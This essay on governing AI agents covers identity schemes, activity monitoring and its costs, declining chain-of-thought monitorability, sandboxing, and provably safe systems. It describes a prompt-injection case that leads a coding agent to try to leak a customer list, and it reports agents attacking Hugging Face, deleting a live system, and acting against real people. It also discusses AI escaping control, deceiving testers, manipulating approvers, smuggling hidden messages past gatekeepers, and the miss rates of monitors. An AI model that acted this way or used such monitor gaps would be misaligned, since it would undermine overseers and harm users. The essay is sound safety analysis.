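Controls would probably work better on the businesses that deal in cryptocurrency. In most large economies, exchanges that convert it to ordinary money must already check their customers, and the issuers of the main digital dollars can freeze those tokens. An agent with plenty of cryptocurrency still has to rent chips from someone, so customer checks by chip providers would limit what it could do with the money.

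### Agents that never register

Someone who plans to commit fraud with an agent won't register it honestly, if at all. Arbel and colleagues add that even careful users have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because a traceable agent exposes them to liability.

Services can refuse agents without IDs, but this works best where a business already has to know its customers. A bank loses little by turning away an unidentified agent, while a shop selling ink would lose a $30 sale to a competitor that doesn't require an ID.

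Refusing to serve unidentified agents works only when they need the other party's cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in, so refusal would not have kept them out. An ID might have helped investigators trace them sooner, but only if the agents had presented it during the attack.

Criminals can also evade the checks by stealing an ID or paying someone to register as the principal, as money launderers pay people to open bank accounts. Tying IDs to secure hardware makes theft harder but doesn't stop people from willingly registering on a criminal's behalf, though investigators could at least question them.

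A more basic problem is that an agent can pretend to be human. Chan and colleagues note that requiring IDs is easy for a service used only by agents, but would be difficult for one that also serves people and ordinary software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs, are unreliable. To keep out unidentified agents, a website may therefore end up requiring everyone else to prove that they are human.

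### Proving that one is human

A website can ask for a passport or a face scan, but it then holds sensitive data on all its visitors. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed an alternative, the personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can then show a website that they have a credential, but not whose it is, using a zero-knowledge proof (a technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it). Each website sees a different pseudonym, much as each business would see a different PPID for Dana's agent.

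World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a similar credential to people who let it scan their irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to suspend data collection in the country, partly over complaints that it had scanned minors.

A personhood credential proves that a real person holds it, but not that the person is the one using it. The holder could lend it to an AI agent, just as people now share passwords. Each person gets only one credential, so a cheat could open one account on a website instead of a thousand. This limit would help against fake reviews and rigged votes, but not against a single agent that does serious harm from one account.

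Requiring people to identify their agents burdens those who have done nothing wrong, especially those who find it hard to prove who they are. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official ID. Flanagan gives the example of someone with a disability who uses an agent to navigate websites. A site that blocks unregistered agents would shut that person out unless they registered the agent and accepted that someone could trace it.

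Using an agent can also reveal more about a person than browsing does. Flanagan describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight to a job interview, and tells it that the flight must suit their medical condition and that their employer must not find out. Services could learn all of this if they could link the agent's requests to one another and to the user. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers, and that leaked records of agents' activity could show attackers which agents are worth hijacking.

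A service often needs to know only that an agent has permission, and Flanagan points out that this doesn't always require the name of the person who gave it. That is a good reason to require IDs for bank accounts and large chip rentals, where customers usually have to give their names anyway, but not for browsing and small purchases. Unidentified agents could still send spam and post fake reviews, and websites would have to keep handling them with moderation and limits on how much one visitor can do.

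## Monitoring what agents do

An ID links an agent to its principal but doesn't show what the agent does once a service lets it in. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to find out. An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Real-time monitoring analyses the activity as it happens, so that someone can step in.

Logs and real-time checks matter more as agents move from answering questions to taking actions. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools for acting directly, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 percent of the tools agents used between November 2024 and February 2026. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A log helps explain a leak like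 that, but a real-time check is needed to stop it early.

### One action, from log to review

Suppose Omar, a programmer at an insurance company, asks a coding agent to find out why a report keeps failing. The agent opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload the company's customer list to a file-sharing website, and it proposes a command that would do so. A well-built monitoring system would handle the command like this:

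1. The agent's software logs Omar's request, the model's written reasoning, the proposed command and the time.
2. A fast automated check reads the command before it runs, and flags it because customer data would leave the company.
3. A slower, more capable check reads the command together with the rest of the session. Omar never asked for an upload, so the software blocks the command and sends an alert.
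4. An analyst on the company's security team reads the log and decides whether this was an attack, a mistake or a false alarm.
5. If it was an attack, the analyst cancels the agent's credentials and warns the model provider about the web page.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses a similar pair of automated checks. It evaluates each action before running it and sends ambiguous ones for further checking (InfoQ, 2026). According to the blog gu-log (2026), it treats only the current code repository as internal by default, and more than 20 rules block actions such as destroying or leaking data.

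According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code normally asked users to approve commands and file changes, which led to the careless approvals that NIST warns about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. That research used sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so it may not reflect ordinary use.

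Adding a second check to auto mode reduced false alarms but missed more real violations. According to gu-log, the first check alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions, while the two checks together wrongly flagged 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent by clearing some actions that the first had rightly flagged. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent.

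### Who sees which part

Four organisations could each have noticed something wrong in Omar's session:

| | Normally sees | Normally misses | Can intervene by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, its reasoning and its proposed actions | What happens in the employer's systems, unless the agent reports it back | Refusing requests or suspending the account |
| Cloud host | How much computing the agent uses and where its traffic goes | The contents of encrypted traffic | Disconnecting the machine |
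| Employer | Omar's request, the agent's actions and the company's own files | Often the model's full reasoning, and similar attacks on other companies | Stopping the session or cancelling credentials |
| File-sharing website | The upload | Who asked for it and why | Rejecting the file or blocking the account |

Chan and colleagues point out that whoever runs an agent can see all its inputs and outputs by default, but may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy. The operator of a website or tool sees only the agent's interactions with it. Nobody combines this information, because it is held by separate companies that have promised their customers confidentiality and may compete with each other. If an agent uses models from two providers, each provider sees only part of the session.

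A company can improve its view of what its own agents do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the payroll firm Gusto sends its agents' tool requests through a gateway that inspects prompts and keeps permissions narrow. Gusto can learn a lot about its own agents this way, but nothing about those at other companies.

### The cost of checking everything

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to store and process. Storage alone probably wouldn't be too expensive. If the bank signed up 5,000 clients a day and each session produced 2 megabytes of text, a year's logs would take up about 3.7 terabytes, which costs less than $100 a month to keep in the cloud. Analysing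 the logs would probably cost far more. Protecting them probably would too, because they contain everything the clients told the bank.

The best evidence on the cost of automated checks comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block answers that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, and the second adds only about 1 percent. Most of the saving comes from first screening every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that adds almost no cost. A separate AI classifier then examines only the exchanges that the probe flags.

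Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the system on a month of real traffic. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of it, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38 percent for the first version. The extra cost of such a system is roughly

extra cost = c₁ + r × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of screening everything, r is the share that goes to the second stage and c₂ is what the second stage would cost if it examined everything. If c₂ were 20 percent and c₁ close to zero, an r of 0.055 would give 1.1 percent. The approach is well established. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, traces it back to object-detection software from 2001.

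These costs may not apply to monitoring agents in general. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, but whether uploading a customer list is a leak, as in Omar's session, or a routine backup depends on what the user wanted and what the employer allows. A check on agents has to read more of the session to determine this. Auto mode's miss rate of 17 percent suggests that this is also harder to get right.

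Srikumar and Nguyen recommend learning from network security, where engineers cope with huge volumes of traffic by sampling it. With a protocol called NetFlow, they may log only one in every 1,000 packets (the small units in which data crosses a network). If an event consists of k packets, the chance of logging at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^k

An event of 5,000 packets has a 99.3 percent chance of appearing in the log, but a single packet has a 0.1 percent chance. Sampling therefore detects floods of traffic well but will probably miss a single harmful command. Anthropic's system doesn't sample in this sense, since the probe runs on every exchange.

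Their other lesson from network security, that companies should monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest, transfers better. A company would monitor an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents run a billion sessions a day and one in a million, or 1,000, is harmful. The first check catches 99 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A second, independent check covers only the flagged sessions. It catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

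| | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent |
| After both checks | about 940 | about 10,000 | 8.6 percent |

People then have to review nearly 11,000 alerts a day. If each alert takes ten minutes and a reviewer reads for six hours a day, one person gets through 36. The company therefore needs about 300 reviewers on duty every day, or around 500 employees after allowing for weekends and holidays. Without the second check, it would need about 28,000 on duty. If each alert took an hour, which is plausible for a long agent session, it would need about 1,800 on duty even with both checks.

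The largest companies would probably find it harder to recruit good reviewers than to pay them. At $100,000 each, 500 employees would cost $50 million a year, or about a hundredth of a cent per session. Srikumar and Nguyen note that judging whether an agent made a defensible decision about a bank client takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. They also cite a finding that 71 percent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and the reviewers in this example would see more than ten false alarms for every real case.

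The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. Suppose 5 percent of the million false alarms come from sessions that both checks wrongly flag, such as authorised security tests that look like attacks. The second check would flag all 50,000 of those again, raising the total number of false alerts from 10,000 to about 60,000. A second check that works differently from the first is therefore more useful than a second copy of it. Anthropic found that its probe and its classifier each detected things the other missed.

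The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common harm is, which nobody knows for agents as a whole. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, the same two checks would flag about 94,000 harmful sessions and 10,000 harmless ones, so nine in ten alerts would be real. In the original example, the checks miss about 60 harmful sessions a day, or more than 20,000 a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the typical missed session is, which could be anything from an embarrassing email to an attack on a hospital.

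### Shared logs and pooled monitoring

To follow Omar's agent from the insurance company to the file-sharing website, an investigator would have to match two sets of records that use different names for the same events. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. From the start, the format would include privacy rules for what companies log, who may read the logs and how long companies keep them. An agent ID in each record would make the matching easier.

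In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann judge that the tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature than those for identifying agents. Monitoring tools mostly work inside individual systems, but standards for recording agents' activity are emerging. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies already use for ordinary software logs, has been developing conventions for AI agents.

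Pooled monitoring would combine warning signs from several companies. Suppose 1 percent of harmless customers show some suspicious pattern at any one provider. If the patterns were unrelated, only one harmless customer in a million would show them at three providers, so three weak signs together would be strong evidence. In practice the patterns are often related. For example, a security researcher with unusual but legitimate habits will look suspicious at every provider.

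The providers would also need to know when they were looking at the same customer. They couldn't do this if each business had a different ID for the customer, unless the registry matched the IDs. A mistaken flag could then lock someone out of every provider, and governments would be tempted to use the combined records for surveillance. Sharing descriptions of attacks is much less intrusive, because it doesn't require naming customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

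### Detecting loss of control from public evidence

Some monitoring could happen without the companies' records. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (June 2026) propose using open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information) to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, human rights investigations and AI safety.

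In the paper's first scenario, an agent escapes from where it was running and acquires resources by itself. In the second, an institution legitimately deploys an agent that goes beyond what its operators intended. Bollinger and colleagues consider the second more urgent because it requires no new abilities. They cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage.

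They list 12 kinds of observable evidence and give priority to three ways of looking for it:

- collecting conversations with AI systems that users have published, and searching them for deception or other worrying behaviour
- using public records of internet addresses and hosting, along with network traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, to spot an AI system making unexpected connections or copying itself
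- comparing what an AI system tells its operators with what it actually does

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already collects published conversations and has documented hundreds of incidents. Bollinger and colleagues rate this method highly for feasibility and value. But it depends on users noticing something odd and posting it, so it will mostly miss agents that work unattended.

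Bollinger and colleagues also write that all three methods can work without the cooperation of AI companies, but they rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or copying as low unless regulators grant access. Outsiders generally can't see the traffic leaving a company's network, and they can compare an agent's statements with its actions only if both are public. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that open sources alone aren't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody had tested their methods on a confirmed case. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later, the detailed evidence was in Hugging Face's own log.

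The paper proposes a monitoring body with members in several countries, independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry. It would work with government AI institutes, which can see some of the companies' private data. It could also track how people treat their agents, since Bollinger and colleagues found that operators review an agent's work less critically once the agent has proved useful. The body would help check what companies report about themselves, but it would be poor at warning of problems unless cloud providers also gave it data.

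### Models that are harder to monitor

Nearly all frontier AI systems have some monitoring, according to the Singapore Consensus, but it varies in rigour and determined attackers can defeat it. Changes in the models themselves are a further problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the relevant property monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of that evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers now typically have one AI model read another's actions and chain of thought.

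UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might deteriorate. By December, the institute had evidence from its own pre-release model tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

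In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It examines two indirect measures: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how much control they have over what they write. Both can rise with ordinary improvements in how developers build and train models. The researchers call the measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. OpenAI relies on this kind of monitoring to argue that its own systems are safe, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

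The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. This training improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose monitorability had not declined. The results are encouraging, but those from three experimental models may not carry over to a frontier system in commercial use, and a developer would have to accept the cost of another training stage.

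A company might not notice the decline by looking at its alerts. If the first check in the illustrative example caught 80 percent of harmful sessions instead of 99 percent, the two checks together would catch 760 harmful sessions a day and miss 240, four times as many as before. But the total number of alerts would fall by less than 2 percent, because nearly all of them were false.

A company can find out how well its monitors work only by testing them on cases where it already knows the answer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators do this from inside AI companies. They would test whether monitors cover every internal use of AI, whether they would detect an agent running without permission, and whether they can be trusted, which is a concern because companies often build monitors from their own internal models.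 Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation that Hobbhahn leads, has announced a first pilot of embedded evaluations with OpenAI.

### Restricting agents instead of watching them

If monitoring is expensive, error-prone and getting harder, it may be better to limit what agents can do. Limits can prevent some failures that developers didn't predict, though Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits assume developers can predict how agents will fail, and that monitoring is needed for the rest. If Omar's agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no internet access, it couldn't upload the customer list for any reason. A sandbox also produces no false alerts for people to review.

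Agents need access to be useful. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent without internet access can't read online documentation for the software it is fixing, and an agent that pays suppliers has to be able to send money. Monitoring is most useful for the access a task requires, once the employer has removed the rest.

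In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used the internet to act against real people. It had given the agents internet access to mimic the tools a real attacker would have. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened that access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AI companies also moved quickly to restrict their systems after that summer's incidents, but Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace. A company that can't see what its agents are doing can't tell whether they have escaped the sandbox.

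Restrictions also make monitoring work better. Suppose that in the illustrative example, 90 percent of sessions ran with so little access that they could do no serious harm, and the company monitored only the other 100 million. If all 1,000 harmful sessions were among those, the two checks would still flag about 940 of them, but only about 1,000 harmless sessions. Nearly half the alerts would be for harmful sessions, and the company would need about 54 reviewers on duty instead of 300.

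Some actions need to be blocked before they happen, however good the monitoring is. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database or sends money that nobody can recover, an alert a minute later comes too late.

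## Requiring proof of safety before machines act

A monitoring system normally lets an agent act unless something looks wrong. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose instead that dangerous machines, such as DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips, act only after a small trusted program has checked a mathematical proof that the action obeys a rule. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think about as well as people.

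Requiring proof is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI. A very capable system may deceive its testers, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. In a later essay, *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that having a person approve each action is a poor substitute, because people are slow and an AI could bribe, blackmail or manipulate them. Omohundro wants people to write the rules and machines to enforce them, and expects this to work where liability law fails.

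### The parts of the proposal

| Term | Meaning | In a DNA synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | Software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a specification | The program that controls the pumps |
| Provable contract | A formal rule that secure hardware enforces by checking compliance before an action happens | "Make nothing on the forbidden list" |
| Provably compliant hardware | A physical device that a provable contract governs | The synthesiser itself |
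| Provable meta-contract | A formal rule about how people may create or change other contracts | "The list changes only if five of seven named biosafety bodies sign" |

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis, originally for modest properties such as type safety (for example, that a program never treats text as a number). Provable contracts generalise smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that move cryptocurrency when certain conditions hold. While a smart contract must specify what to do in every situation, a provable contract sets only the limits, and the AI may propose any action that it can prove stays within them.

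Whoever can change a contract controls the machine, so the meta-contracts that govern changes to contracts are very important. A voting rule is easy to write formally. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that the highest meta-contract might encode basic human values, which would be much harder to formalize.

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn those methods into ordinary code with a proof attached. Omohundro's later essay describes a design that is far easier to build, in which the AI can remain a black box because the contract acts as a gatekeeper and checks only what the AI proposes to do.

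### A DNA order, step by step

Many companies that sell DNA already compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do so voluntarily. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with benchtop machines, and a built-in check would be most useful there.

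In one possible provable contract for such a machine, a trusted body compiles a list of forbidden stretches of DNA, each 50 bases long. It publishes only a hash of each stretch, to keep the sequences secret. It sorts the hashes from lowest to highest and signs each pair of neighbouring hashes. A university then orders a sequence of 1,000 bases.

1. The AI that manages the machine cuts the order into overlapping stretches of 50 bases. There are 1,000 − 50 + 1 = 951 of them.
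2. The AI computes the hash of each stretch and finds the two neighbours on the list that it falls between. If the hash is 4,718 and the list goes straight from 4,702 to 4,755, the stretch isn't on the list. (Real hashes are much longer.) The 951 signed pairs are the proof.
3. The checker, a short program in the machine's secure hardware, recomputes all 951 hashes, confirms that each falls between its two neighbours, and verifies the signatures and the version of the list.
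4. If everything is correct, the machine makes exactly the sequence that the checker read. If a single pair is missing or wrong, the machine refuses and records the reason.

To get a forbidden sequence past the checker, the AI would need a signed pair of hashes with the forbidden hash strictly between them. No such pair exists, and the AI can't forge the trusted body's signature. The protection therefore depends on the checker, the hardware, the list and the signatures, not on the AI's honesty.

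For a rule this simple, a machine that stored the whole list could look up each stretch, with no AI or proof. Proofs are more useful for harder questions, such as whether any order could make a new version of the control software produce a listed sequence. Testing every order is impossible, because there are 4^1000 (about 10^602) possible sequences of 1,000 bases, but a proof can cover them all.

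### Why checking is cheap

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check a 100-step proof by reading its 100 steps, but finding one by trying every candidate can take far longer. If there are two options at every step, there are 2^n candidate proofs with n steps. For 100 steps that is about 10^30, and a computer that tested a billion candidates a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

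The program that checks a proof can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. People can read 300 lines and convince themselves that the code is correct, which nobody can do with a frontier model.

An AI can find a proof without trying every candidate. If it correctly guesses the statement that a 100-step proof reaches halfway, it can look for two 50-step proofs instead. That leaves 2^50 + 2^50 candidates, about 2 × 10^15, which the same computer would check in 26 days. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped language models would supply good guesses of this kind.

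A long proof can also be compressed into a short certificate. With a zero-knowledge proof, a drug company could show that its order was permitted without revealing the sequence to whoever audits the machine.

### Rules nobody can write down

Checking that a DNA sequence is not on a list of dangerous ones is easy, but it doesn't prove that the sequence is safe. An altered version of a dangerous sequence may no longer match the list and still be dangerous. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that suppliers' screening software missed some of them. Updated software caught most of the rewritten versions, but not all. A stricter machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had already approved. That rule is just as easy to check, but it would prevent much of the research that people buy synthesisers for.

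In places, Tegmark and Omohundro go further and imagine design software that refuses to produce anything that isn't provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, let alone how an arbitrary new sequence would affect everyone exposed to it.

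Nora Ammann, who helped write a later and broader version of the proposal, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the rule can be stricter than necessary instead of exact. For example, one could show that a virus won't infect people by checking that none of the proteins it encodes could help it enter a human cell, whatever else remained unknown about it. Such a rule would also block some useful gene therapies. The check is an improvement because it replaces an undefined word with a specific question. But it covers only infection, and a gene for a toxin can hurt people without infecting anyone. It also needs a reliable model of how proteins bind to each other.

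Some safety rules for general-purpose agents are also hard to state formally. A small program can enforce "Total payments stay below $100." "Nothing from the customer database leaves the company's network" is harder to enforce, but engineers can at least state it precisely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives "Never give harmful advice" as an example of a rule that resists formal statement. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rough substitute for the rule may work well in ordinary conditions but fail when a capable AI searches for actions that satisfy it.

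Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, and recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid. This falls far short of making general-purpose AI as a whole provably safe. For agents, proof seems better suited to the limits on what they can spend, read, send or switch on than to their judgement within those limits.

### Does a missing proof mean there is a flaw?

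Tegmark and Omohundro have a more general argument for insisting on proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

For a finite formal model, the first half of this claim is correct, and showing it doesn't require Gödel. Let R be the set of states the system can reach. If every state in R is safe, checking them one by one proves it. If some state in R is unsafe, the steps that lead to it are a violation.

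The list can be far too long to write down. A device with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, so one kilobyte allows 2^8192, or about 10^2466, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A much shorter proof may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. Engineers who search for a proof and fail therefore can't conclude that the system has a flaw, because it may be safe even if every proof of its safety is too long to write down.

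An attacker has the same difficulty in reverse, because a violation can exist but be impractical to exploit. Anyone who guesses a lock's secret 256-bit key can open it, but at a trillion trillion guesses a second, that would take around 10^45 years. Every system that relies on digital signatures, including the DNA machine, has a violation of this kind. Nobody has proved that forging a signature must be hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard because many clever people have tried and failed.

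Provable contracts would thus fail the test that their inventors set for everything else. Tegmark and Omohundro would presumably answer that the proof can assume signatures are unforgeable, as proofs in cryptography usually do. That is reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption being true. The argument works better as a warning to engineers that complicated software nobody has tried to verify nearly always has flaws, and that AI is getting good at finding them.

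### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof about a physical machine is a proof about a description of the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues designed their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, around this fact. It has three components. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may limit the probability of an unacceptable effect rather than rule it out, for instance by showing that a part has at most a 1 percent chance of overheating.

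The model may still be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give the chance that the system really does meet its specification as

P ≥ (1 − ε)^n

A power grid controller might act once a second, using a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. Over a day, or 86,400 steps, the safety guarantee would hold with a probability of at least 92 percent. Over 30 days, that falls to 7.5 percent. These are lower bounds, because many model errors would do no damage. Repeating the safety proof each morning doesn't improve the 30-day figure by itself, because the daily probabilities still multiply to 7.5 percent. It does help if the operators also compare the previous day's predictions with what happened and correct the model.

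Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that its landing software would run without certain internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson also points out that a model of the physical world needs detailed data about initial conditions, which is often unobtainable. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that guaranteed safe AI mostly shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. That effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

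Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature needs far less data than one that predicts the temperature, and it may be all that a safety rule requires. A monitor can also compare the model with events in real time and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when they diverge. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this sort are feasible, and adds that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second complaint is unfair, because a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions is a good reason to monitor those conditions. The first is harder to dismiss for anything that involves people, and another commenter asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology.

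Dickson accuses the field of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper lets specifications include probabilities of harm and doesn't depend on a zero rate. Both have a point, because the accusation fits the 2023 paper much better. That paper describes machines for which breaking a contract is "provably physically impossible".

Another problem is confirming that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson doubts that anyone could confirm this for every transistor. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, similar to the guarantee processors proposed for AI chips. Verified software has failed before because of the hardware it ran on. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory locations so often that bits in neighbouring locations flip, which a proof about the software alone would not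 rule out.

Tegmark and Omohundro list much of this as unsolved. An attacker can feed a false picture to a single camera, so they want several sensors that check one another, and a theory of how much to trust their combined readings. They also suggest that devices erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, but this would let anyone disable a machine by tampering with it.

### What AI theorem provers change

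Tegmark and Omohundro split making proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they thought the last two were the hard ones. The best AI prover they could cite had proved 82.6 percent of Metamath theorems, most of which people had proved long before. By late 2026, AI systems were settling open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer can check line by line. Cost and time still limit what can be done with very large programs, but a shortage of people who can write formal proofs no longer has to limit it.

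A stronger prover doesn't help much with the remaining problem, the specification, because a proof can't show that a specification matches what people intended. For example, if the specification for a program that sorts a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A careful programmer would also require the output to contain the same names as the input. For a power station or a hospital, there may be thousands of such conditions, and an AI under pressure to produce a proof has a strong incentive to exploit a missing one.

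The length of formal rules makes this worse. Omohundro reports that formal versions of a text are 4 to 10 times as long as the original, so a 50-page safety manual would become 200 to 500 pages of formal statements. AI can draft these, and Ammann suggests also using it to generate surprising examples of what a draft rule would permit, to help people notice what they left out. People would still have to read and approve the result, or the AI would in effect be writing its own rules.

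Proving things about the AI models themselves remains much harder. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of even a small model, with a few billion parameters, completely intractable for verification tools. Replacing neural networks with explicit code would avoid this problem, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete at the tasks machine learning does best. In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds warns against relying on AI that only answers questions, because a user can ask it which action to take next, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. This objection applies less to the gatekeeper than to the rest of the proposal, since the gatekeeper checks the action whether it comes from a question-answering tool or an agent.

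A hostile AI with many acceptable answers to choose from could use its choice to get a hidden message or flaw past a gatekeeper. Ammann notes that if the AI must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical problems have only one correct answer, but a designer can reduce the number of acceptable answers.

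### Hardening real software

Formal verification has its best record in ordinary software. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a proof that its code meets its specification. It contains about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 11 person-years. At that rate, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 50,000 person-years. Most software has no proof mainly because of the labor required, which is also the main thing AI could change.

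In a programme called HACMS, the US military research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who started with access to one part of its computer couldn't reach the flight controls. Verified code has also spread to consumer products such as Firefox, which has used it for some of its encryption since 2017.

AI-assisted repair has progressed faster but offers less protection. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average of about $152 per task. Two months later, Google DeepMind said that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. A patch removes one flaw and leaves the others for whoever finds them first. Ammann argues that AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas verified software could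 end the contest between them. It would do so only for attacks that the specification covers, but that would still be a large gain for something like a login system.

Rewriting old code is an intermediate option. Dalrymple and colleagues describe using language models to translate programs from C into Rust, a language that rules out many common memory errors, with a proof that the new program behaves like the old one. The old program serves as most of the specification, so nobody has to write one from scratch. By 2024, researchers had done this kind of translation for some simple kinds of program.

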